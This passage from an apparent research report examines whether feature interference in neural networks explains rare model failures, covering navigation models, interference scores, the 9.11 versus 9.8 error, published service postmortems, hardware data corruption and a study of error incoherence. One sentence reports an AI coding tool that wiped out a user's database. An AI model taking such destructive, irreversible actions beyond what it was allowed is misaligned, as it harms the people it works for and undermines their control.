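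A test set of ordinary rides would therefore greatly underestimate the error rate on long journeys, as the hypothesis about rare failures predicts. TaxiGPT fits the hypothesis less well in two ways. First, its failures are not especially rare. Vafa and colleagues found that more than 95% of routes were valid when they drew origins and destinations as in training, but that still leaves far more errors than one in a billion. Second, the failures share a recognisable condition instead of each having its own odd trigger, so a developer who tried a few hundred long routes would find them.

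### Recovered and fatal slips

In 1,500 stress rides, a wrong intersection was the most active one at 1.5% of steps. About two-thirds of these slips corrected themselves within five moves. The same internal error can be recovered from or become fatal, depending on whether the model makes an illegal move before its position signal returns to the true intersection.

Many slips do no harm, partly because of how the features are arranged, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions in activation space, even when they are far apart in the city. For 61% of intersections, the closest neighbour in that space has exactly the same legal moves, compared with fewer than 10% expected by chance. If the model confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move is likely to be legal anyway.

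This arrangement differs from those in the toy models, where features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, and in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, where the features that overlapped were those that often occurred together. A taxi is never at two intersections at once, yet TaxiGPT points their features in similar directions if the intersections call for similar outputs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reported the same tendency in several sequence models and treated it as a shortcoming, because the models grouped different situations that merely had the same legal next moves. TaxiGPT also groups intersections this way, but it still has an accurate map, and the grouping limits the damage from interference.

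The same grouping would offer less protection when the next step is a poor guide to the consequences. For example, two similar drugs might fit equally well into a sentence about dosing, even though confusing them could harm a patient.

The second protection is that the model works out its position partly from earlier ones. When the researchers removed position information from all previous steps of rides with about 30 moves, the model's accuracy on its current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. After a slip, the model can use positions from before the error to recover. The researchers tested this on 400 slips from which the model had recovered at the next move. With only the three most recent positions available, it recovered from 43.5% of them, compared with finding the right position in 74% of matched cases without a slip.

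### Less room, fewer slips

Wider layers should reduce interference if everything else stays the same, but much else can differ between models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes two narrower models, with 384 dimensions. Like TaxiGPT, they have 48 layers and were trained on random walks.

| Model | Dimensions | Angle to the closest neighbour | Steps with a slip |
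|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiGPT | 1,600 | 48° | 1.52% |
| Narrow model | 384 | 47° | 0.56% |
| Narrow model, also trained to predict its next internal state | 384 | 42° | 0.24% |

The model with the most overlap between neighbours (the smallest angle) had the lowest error rate. Longer training probably explains part of the difference, since the narrow models went through the training data six times and TaxiGPT once. Still, the amount of overlap did not predict the error rate. A strong, steady signal for the true position can compensate for overlapping directions, so measuring overlap alone would be a poor way to estimate how often a deployed model fails.

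### How far the result carries over to language models

TaxiGPT is well suited to this kind of analysis. Its world has a few thousand positions, exactly one of which is correct at any time, and a map shows whether a move is legal. A language model represents millions of features, many of them active at once, and often no one can say which should be active. A language model's layers may also correct errors differently, as the small effects in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's perturbation experiments suggest.

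Language models may not track changing situations in the same way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models descriptions of boxes whose contents changed. The models collected the relevant information only when they reached a question about a particular box, rather than keeping a running record of every box. When an object was removed from a box, the models marked the object as removed, regardless of the box. When told to remove a hat from a box that did not contain it, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of its real box in 84% of cases. Erasing the mark at a single layer corrected about two-thirds of these errors. The model had lost track of an object, much as TaxiGPT loses track of the taxi, but the cause was a learned shortcut.

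A closer parallel comes from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which studied how nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters look up paired items in a list, such as who loves which food. The models partly rely on an item's position in the list. In the middle of a 20-item list, this position signal becomes diffuse, and when the researchers transplanted it from one prompt into another, the model often picked an item near the intended position. Other signals, based on the words themselves, help compensate. The weak position signal, the confusion between neighbours and the backup source of information all resemble TaxiGPT. But the paper does not attribute the weakness to superposition, and neighbouring positions could be hard to distinguish for other reasons.

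Language models also sometimes give a wrong answer while still representing the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked for the partner of one word. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, a probe recovered the correct partner in an average of about 32% of failed trials, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight partners at random. In a similar task, the researchers pushed the activations toward the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models and corrected more failures than random pushes of the same size.

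The method is more practical than the repairs to TaxiGPT because its probe did not require the right answer. However, it turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not identify the cause of the original errors. Most of their models failed often, and the two that answered more than 94% of trials correctly made too few errors for the main measurement, so the method has not been tested on the rare failures of a reliable model.

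## Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

Across the three navigation models, overlap between intersections predicted the error rate poorly, but it could still show which inputs are riskiest within a single model. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with a method that ranks combinations of concepts by the angles between their directions. The method needs only the model's activations for each concept separately, so a developer can rank a combination without running any query that contains it.

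### The compositional interference score

Suppose a query combines a set $S$ of concepts with directions $a_i$. Its compositional interference score, or CI, is

$$\mathrm{CI}(S) = \max_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)| .$$

The risk score for a set of concepts is based on the angles between them. Each concept's total is the sum of the absolute cosines of its angles with the others, and the largest total is the score. Two concepts 85 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.09, which is also their score. A pair 60 degrees apart scores 0.5 and ranks as riskier. Adding a third concept to the second pair, 80 degrees from the first concept and perpendicular to the second, gives totals of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.17, so the score rises to 0.67.

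A false activation involves an absent feature, but this score compares only concepts that are present, and it is less obvious why overlap between those should cause errors. When two features 60 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, each has a readout of 1.5, so both appear too strong but neither is lost. Lu and colleagues argue that later layers read features along slightly wrong directions. They prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the overlap among the active features. For two concepts 60 degrees apart, the bound is about 22% higher than for two perpendicular ones. That difference could cause errors in borderline cases, but it would hardly explain a large drop in accuracy.

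The score also uses absolute values, so it treats 120 degrees the same as 60, even though the two angles can cause different problems. At 120 degrees, overlap weakens both features, as in the earlier three-direction example, so the network may miss one.

### Removing what the prompts have in common

Lu and colleagues estimate a direction by running the model on a simple query and recording the residual stream at the last token, usually in a layer near the middle. For the birth year of the author of *1984*, one simple query asks who wrote *1984* and the other asks when George Orwell was born.

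The recorded vectors also reflect the format, language and type of task, and this shared background can affect the angles between vectors more than the concepts do. Suppose each vector has a background part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, perpendicular to each other. Two unrelated concepts from the same type of task share the background, so their vectors have a cosine of 0.9. Two concepts that are 60 degrees apart but come from tasks with perpendicular backgrounds have a cosine of only 0.05, so the raw angles wrongly rank the unrelated pair as more similar.

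Lu and colleagues therefore sort the vectors into clusters with similar backgrounds and subtract each cluster's average. If the concept parts average to about zero within a cluster, this leaves only the concept parts, and the two cosines become 0 and 0.5.

The results depend heavily on centring. In the test with two-step questions, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21 with centring and +0.18 without it, which made questions with more overlap appear easier. For the main experiments, Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at plots. They later used an automatic method for additional models, which leaves less room for choosing clusters that happen to give good results. They chose the layer using a development set, which in the first test was 10% of the held-out examples.

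### Commands, questions and facts

Lu and colleagues judge the ranking by its PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. If someone inspects examples from the highest score downward, precision is the share of inspected examples that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the overall failure rate.

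The first test used SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers, varying their width and the share of the training commands each received. The table shows each network's accuracy, with the correlation between CI and correctness in brackets. A negative correlation means the network fails more often on commands with more overlap.

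| Training commands used | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% (−0.07) | 70.3% (−0.28) | 79.4% (−0.18) | 79.2% (−0.22) |
| 8% | 46.8% (−0.12) | 96.3% (−0.16) | 95.7% (−0.17) | 95.7% (−0.18) |
| 16% | 76.7% (−0.08) | 99.0% (−0.11) | 98.3% (−0.05) | 98.5% (−0.14) |
| 32% | 95.0% (−0.14) | 99.5% (−0.05) | 99.7% (−0.07) | 99.2% (−0.04) |
| 64% | 94.7% (−0.18) | 99.5% (+0.03) | 99.9% (−0.02) | 99.8% (−0.05) |
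| 80% | 96.0% (−0.08) | 99.6% (+0.05) | 99.8% (+0.03) | 99.9% (−0.04) |

PR-AUC was higher than the failure rate for every network. The ranking was also significantly better than random for all networks with accuracies between 20% and 99%. Above 99%, the correlations were close to zero, and three were slightly positive.

The score worked less well for the shortest commands, which combine only two concepts. Many of the model's errors on these commands were confusions between operators, such as three jumps for "jump twice" or four steps for "walk thrice". An overlap between "twice" and "thrice" might well cause such errors, but CI cannot detect it because "thrice" is not part of the command "jump twice". CI would therefore miss errors caused by the false activation of a concept that is not in the command.

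The second test used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and 26 sets of two-step questions. Some sets asked for facts, and others combined arithmetic operations. Each integer set had 1,000 examples. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly on its own. Across individual questions, the correlation between the score and correctness was −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness. When they grouped questions with similar scores and compared the averages, the correlation was −0.86. The score is therefore much better at predicting average accuracy across a group than whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

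Two other models gave similar results. OLMo-7B failed on 79% of the questions, and the ranking reached a PR-AUC of 0.84. Qwen2.5-14B failed on 60%, with a PR-AUC of 0.70. In both, accuracy did not rise steadily within the top tenth of the ranking. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the strongest overlaps may be helpful, like those Prieto and colleagues found between related words.

In the third test, models had to recall facts in ten languages. A language is too varied to represent with a single direction, so Lu and colleagues used a subspace for each one, fitted to thousands of text samples. They scored the overlap between that subspace and the direction for the same fact in English, so the method does not require translating the question. The table gives the PR-AUC for each model, with the failure rate in brackets.

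| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.42 (0.22) | 0.38 (0.32) | 0.24 (0.22) |
| Spanish | 0.51 (0.33) | 0.61 (0.47) | 0.35 (0.24) |
| Russian | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.87 (0.72) | 0.58 (0.40) |
| French | 0.49 (0.35) | 0.53 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.17) |
| Hungarian | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.42) | 0.71 (0.63) |
| Chinese | 0.65 (0.59) | 0.66 (0.59) | 0.23 (0.24) |
| Ukrainian | 0.67 (0.60) | 0.75 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.42) |
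| Japanese | 0.70 (0.61) | 0.41 (0.40) | 0.37 (0.31) |
| Vietnamese | 0.72 (0.63) | 0.90 (0.83) | 0.71 (0.57) |
| Korean | 0.77 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.55 (0.42) |

The ranking's average precision was higher than the failure rate, which is what a random ranking would give, in 29 of the 30 cases. The best result was for Dutch in Llama-3.2-3B, where average precision was almost twice that of a random ranking. For Korean in the same model, the gain was less than a tenth. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, whose training included a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a language.

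The paper does not state the number of test examples. Its comparisons of whole topics are also less stable than those of individual facts. For 20 topics in Japanese, one analysis gave a correlation of −0.66 between overlap and accuracy. Another, using held-out facts and rank correlations, gave −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the angles cause the errors

Unlike the researchers who edited TaxiGPT's position signal, Lu and colleagues did not change any angles to see whether the errors changed. Overlap may therefore accompany the errors without causing them.

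Rarity in training could cause both high scores and errors. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which would give them a high score. A model would also have had little training on combining them, so it might fail on them even if the overlap did no harm. Command length could also cause both, since longer commands contain more concepts and are harder anyway. Lu and colleagues found that the SCAN trend mostly persisted among commands of the same length, and they also ran controls for frequency and co-occurrence. Outsiders can't count how often two concepts occurred together in the Llama models' training data, because Meta has not released it. Researchers could do this for OLMo, whose training data are public.

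The angle may also measure how similar two questions are, because each direction in the two-step test comes from a whole query, not an isolated concept. If both steps ask for a number, their vectors may be close together, and the model may be more likely to stop after the first step and give that step's answer. This error would come from confusing similar tasks, which can happen without any accidental overlap.

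Retraining with different random seeds helps separate these explanations. In the toy network of Olah and colleagues, accidental connections differed from one seed to the next. If accidental overlaps cause the errors, a network's own angles should predict its failures better than another network's angles do. In a check across 75 seeds, a network's own ranking was the better predictor in 42 cases, and chance would give about 38. This is weak evidence for a cause specific to each network. The score may mostly identify combinations that are difficult for any network trained on the same data. Networks may also develop similar overlaps, as in some of Stevinson and colleagues' experiments. This comparison could not detect a causal effect if they did.

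### Attribute confusion in an image model

An earlier study, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025), looked for a similar link in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and serves as the visual part of many vision-language models. These models often attach a property to the wrong object. The researchers gave CLIP the caption "a green square" with an image of a red square and a green circle. The parts of the image that most influenced the match included both objects.

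Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues made 500 images of simple objects to test whether shared neurons explain such confusion. The objects had 16 possible features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, the researchers took the 30 images that activated it most and calculated what share of the features in those images was red, square and so on. One neuron responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink. They then used the 1,000 most selective neurons to calculate a superposition score for each pair of features, and compared it with how often CLIP's image representations fell closer to the wrong feature's average. Pairs with higher scores had more of these errors, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

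A more serious problem is that the study's score does not measure how much two features share neurons. For each neuron, it adds the share for one feature to the share for the other, then sums over neurons. The total for red and square is 2 if one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, and it is also 2 if both neurons respond equally to red and squares. The score is high whenever many neurons respond to either feature, even if none responds to both. A better measure of shared neurons would still not establish interference, because features can share neurons and have perpendicular directions. The study also counted misplaced image representations as errors, rather than wrong answers from a complete vision-language model. It is therefore very weak evidence that interference causes attribute confusion.

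### The comparison of 9.8 and 9.11

The best-known language model error that researchers have linked to unrelated features is the claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In October 2024, Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI models, released Monitor, which describes in words what activates each neuron. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt lists this error among the puzzles he and his colleagues studied with Monitor. They found that neurons tied to Bible verses were active during the comparison, and that suppressing these neurons improved the model's answers.

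Interference may not have caused this error, even though scripture has nothing to do with arithmetic. Chapter and verse numbers look like decimals, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Version numbers follow the same rule, so version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8. A model that has read many such references may have learned that 9.11 comes later, and then applied this to decimals. A larger network without any interference could learn the same thing from the same text. The suppression experiment shows that the neurons contributed to the error, but not that an accidental overlap activated them.

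Models also make the opposite mistake of treating version numbers as decimals, which supports this reading. When 16x Eval asked which version was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered 9.9 and used decimal arithmetic to explain its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 9.11, but its explanation also confused version numbers with decimals. Each convention is correct in its own context, and the models had trouble selecting the right one.

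Other explanations don't involve interference. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation, because models often receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 11 is bigger than 9. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, most of its errors are exact multiples of 10 or 100. This suggests that the model represents numbers digit by digit instead of by their size, which could also make comparisons unreliable.

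The prompt's format may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a simpler one. However, each format was run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, which amounts to little more than one observation per format. The paper also labels its prompts inconsistently, and for other models it gives impossible error rates, such as 95% from ten runs. More usefully, it reports that Llama compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats. If this result holds up, neither the order of Bible verses nor tokenisation fully explains the error, since both should also cause it with 8.7 and 8.12. The number 9.11 may have associations of its own, such as the date of the September 11 attacks.

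The error was common, whatever its cause. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that in July 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Small models still had trouble with related tasks much later. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 50% to 70% accurate at comparing numbers in different notations, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 scored over 92%.

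Recent leading models no longer seem to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll of AI models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered correctly, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned the confusion with version numbers. All four models in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?* also answered correctly. These polls took only one answer per model, so they would probably miss an error that occurred one time in twenty, but they suggest that a once typical error is now at least uncommon. Developers would find a rare failure harder to notice, and have less reason to fix it, than an error that millions of people could reproduce with a single question.

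### From frequent errors to rare ones

Lu and colleagues' results are the most relevant to the hypothesis about rare failures, because their score can be used to identify particular combinations in advance. Overlap was a modest but fairly consistent predictor of errors that happened between about 1.5% and 80% of the time. Even the lowest of these rates is 15,000 times one in a million.

The same relationship may not hold at such low rates. In the SCAN networks, it faded as accuracy approached 100%. This is partly because a correlation with a rare outcome tends to be small, but the failures that remain in a nearly perfect network may also have different causes. If training has reduced the most damaging overlaps, the remaining errors could come from absent features, as with "twice" and "thrice", or from dozens of features that each contribute a little. CI would miss both, since it covers only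 the few main concepts a researcher chose to measure.

A predictor also has to be much stronger to be useful for rare errors. Doubling the failure rate among the selected queries, as the score roughly did for Dutch, raises a rate of one in five to two in five, but a rate of one in a million to only one in 500,000. The score would help far more if nearly all rare failures occurred among the pairs of concepts with the most extreme overlaps. Testing this would take about 100 million graded answers to observe 100 failures at a rate of one in a million. This is most feasible for artificial tasks like SCAN, where a program can generate the commands and check every answer.

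## Rare failures in deployed systems and the causes that were found

In two published postmortems, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced six intermittent faults that users had noticed as vague or contradictory drops in quality. Changes in the software, the settings or the text that the models received caused all six, although some of the errors looked much like those expected from interference.

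### Misrouted requests and stray Thai characters

In August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

The first bug appeared on August 5. It sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and these servers gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers.

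| Where and when | Share of requests misrouted | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, from August 5 | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Sonnet 4, worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 160,000 |
| Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | less than 0.0004% | fewer than 4 |

A single bug caused misrouting rates that differed by a factor of at least 40,000. Misrouting on Vertex AI was about as rare as the failures that the interference hypothesis is meant to explain, so rarity alone is weak evidence of a failure's cause.

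About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so someone who tried again in the same conversation would often have received another poor answer and might reasonably have thought their question was the problem.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that engineers deployed on August 25 to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The cause was the software around the network, although a false activation of a "Thai" feature might also put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply. Anthropic reversed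 the change on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It did not publish the share of requests affected.

### A compiler fault in token selection

The third bug affected the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. Claude's software ranks the possible tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 0.99, and picks at random among those. Each model is spread over dozens of chips, so the software has to rank the tokens across chips.

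The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor is designed for 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, 0.4120 and 0.4130 round to the same number, so two tokens could be tied in one operation but not in another. When operations produced different top tokens, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the ranking. Anthropic had noticed such losses in December 2024 and added a workaround.

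On August 26, 2025, engineers deployed code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. A compiler bug sometimes made the results completely wrong, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so whether one person's request failed could depend on how many other people were using the service.

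The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A failure caused by interference would normally repeat if the whole input stayed the same, so this pattern is evidence against interference.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code from that model on September 4. User reports about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so engineers removed the code from that model on September 12. They suspected that the bug had also affected some Sonnet 4 requests and removed the code there as a precaution, although an extensive investigation failed to reproduce the bug. Even with the weights, the source code and a known bug to look for, they could not determine whether Sonnet 4 had been affected. An outsider who fails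 to reproduce a strange answer lacks this access and learns much less about its cause.

A software fault of this kind is easy to test for once someone suspects it. The engineers' short test program gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing its results on the two kinds of chip would have exposed the error without any language model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of such tests. Engineers can't test for interference this way, because nobody has a copy of the model without it.

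### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Before these changes reached all users, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but none of these caught the problems. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model may write one wrong token, continue sensibly and still reach the right final answer, and many benchmarks check only that answer.

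The evaluations were also noisy. If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. At its initial rate of 0.8%, the routing bug would have lowered that score by about 0.6 points even if it had spoiled every answer it touched. Tests that did not run on the live service might not have encountered the bug at all. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

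User reports were more sensitive but harder to interpret. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and most users saw nothing wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures they were trying to explain. The same rules would hinder a search for interference even more, because it requires the exact input.

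### Claude Code in spring 2026

The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces several weeks of complaints to three changes to the product, made while the models stayed the same.

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less thinking before answers, which users noticed as lower intelligence |
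| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its employees' use of the product. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

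The deletion bug shows how an ordinary programming mistake can make a model seem confused. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to it later. Engineers wanted to delete the older reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour of inactivity, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the software deleted even the current turn's reasoning. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

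The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Rare combinations of conditions can escape testing in ordinary software, as rare combinations of features might in a neural network.

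An instruction in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. This established that the instruction did damage, which was enough for Anthropic to fix the problem, but not how it did so inside the model. The model may have had less room to work out problems in writing, or the new text may have disturbed features that matter for coding.

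InfoQ (2026) reports another complaint, which the postmortem left out. Claude Code passed some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected, and only detailed logs showed when it did. For those users, an occasional weak answer may have come from a different model.

### Silent hardware errors

Chips can also produce wrong numbers without any warning, which is called silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that these errors get past safeguards like error-correcting codes, which use extra stored bits to detect and repair changed data. The errors are rare on any one device, but heat, heavy workloads and the number of devices make them more likely in a large system.

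*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects data corruption rates from several organisations. Meta found silent data corruption on about one machine in 1,000, and it can occur every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. In an older study of stored data at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, researchers wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 computers over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in 800 million.

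None of these figures measures how often users get wrong answers. If one machine in 1,000 is faulty and each reply uses one machine, then 2.5 million of 2.5 billion daily messages go through a faulty machine. If each reply uses ten machines, about 25 million do. Most of those replies would probably be fine, since a defect may affect only certain operations or values. If a faulty machine caused an error in one reply in a million, the service would produce between 2.5 and 25 such errors a day. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the example shows that hardware could cause failures about as rare as those in the interference hypothesis.

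The effect of an error depends on which part of a number it changes. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic used for probabilities, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. In the middle of a network, later layers would probably absorb the first error, as they absorbed small disturbances in the perturbation experiments, but the second would probably ruin the reply. Errors of intermediate size could push the activations toward a wrong but coherent answer, much as a false activation might.

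Hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulation in which researchers introduced faults into the logic gates of a production-class graphics chip. The corrupted results included infinities, invalid numbers and values wiped to zero. When bits flipped, usually more than one did.

### Would investigators recognise interference?

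Anthropic attributes none of the six faults in its postmortems to feature interference. Among errors of widely used models, the closest candidate is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, but a learned association explains that error at least as well as interference does.

The lack of a confirmed case would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if investigators regularly looked for interference, but the methods in these postmortems were suited to finding other causes. Engineers noticed a rise in complaints, reviewed recent changes, and checked whether reversing one solved the problem. Interference is present in a model's weights from release. Unless users or prompts change, it should cause odd answers at a low, steady rate, so engineers would see no sudden start and have no recent change to reverse.

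Anthropic does not describe examining the model's internal features in either postmortem. It had little reason to examine them once a software change explained the complaints. Published incidents are also not a random sample, because companies are more likely to investigate and publish a problem that affects thousands of people than one strange answer.

The lack of failures attributed to interference may be only weak evidence that it does not cause them. Suppose interference causes one in ten unexplained odd answers, and investigators recognise it in one in a hundred of those cases. A thousand investigations would then produce one attribution on average, with a 37% chance of none. If investigators could recognise half the cases, finding none would be much stronger evidence.

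The postmortems are much better evidence about sudden declines in quality than about isolated failures. All six faults began with a change someone had made, so it makes sense to suspect such a change first when complaints rise. A news report from July 2025 described an isolated failure, in which an AI coding tool from the company Replit wiped out a database. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as an example of failures that seem random and serve no coherent goal. Interference is only one of several possible causes of such behaviour.

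### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's error is random in this sense. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

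For multiple-choice questions, the researchers usually took 30 samples per question, three for each of ten randomly chosen sets of worked examples placed before the question. The table applies one of their three formulas, the Brier score, to a question where the correct answer is A and the model always chooses A or B.

| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
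| Answers B at random in 30% of attempts | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| Answers B every time with one of the ten sets of examples, and A with the others | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran the experiments in summer 2025, when these models were recent, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed.

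In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

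Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging answers from o4-mini, with 320 samples per question, reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. In the example with 30% random errors, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.42 to 0.042 and error-incoherence from 70% to about 19%.

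### Objections to the study

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with ordinary incoherence, because a model that is almost never wrong scores as highly incoherent if its few errors vary. He also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. The research team conceded in a reply that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

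The finding about longer reasoning is better supported, but its explanation is disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two options, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

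*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a mechanism closer to the one in TaxiGPT. Its author expects that most variable errors in long tasks occur because important information loses influence as the text grows. To test this, the author suggests inserting the information again just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears. This resembles the TaxiGPT experiment, in which restoring the position signal prevented many illegal moves. The author had not run the proposed test, and a positive result would not show whether interference or something else had weakened the signal.

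### Why the split cannot isolate interference

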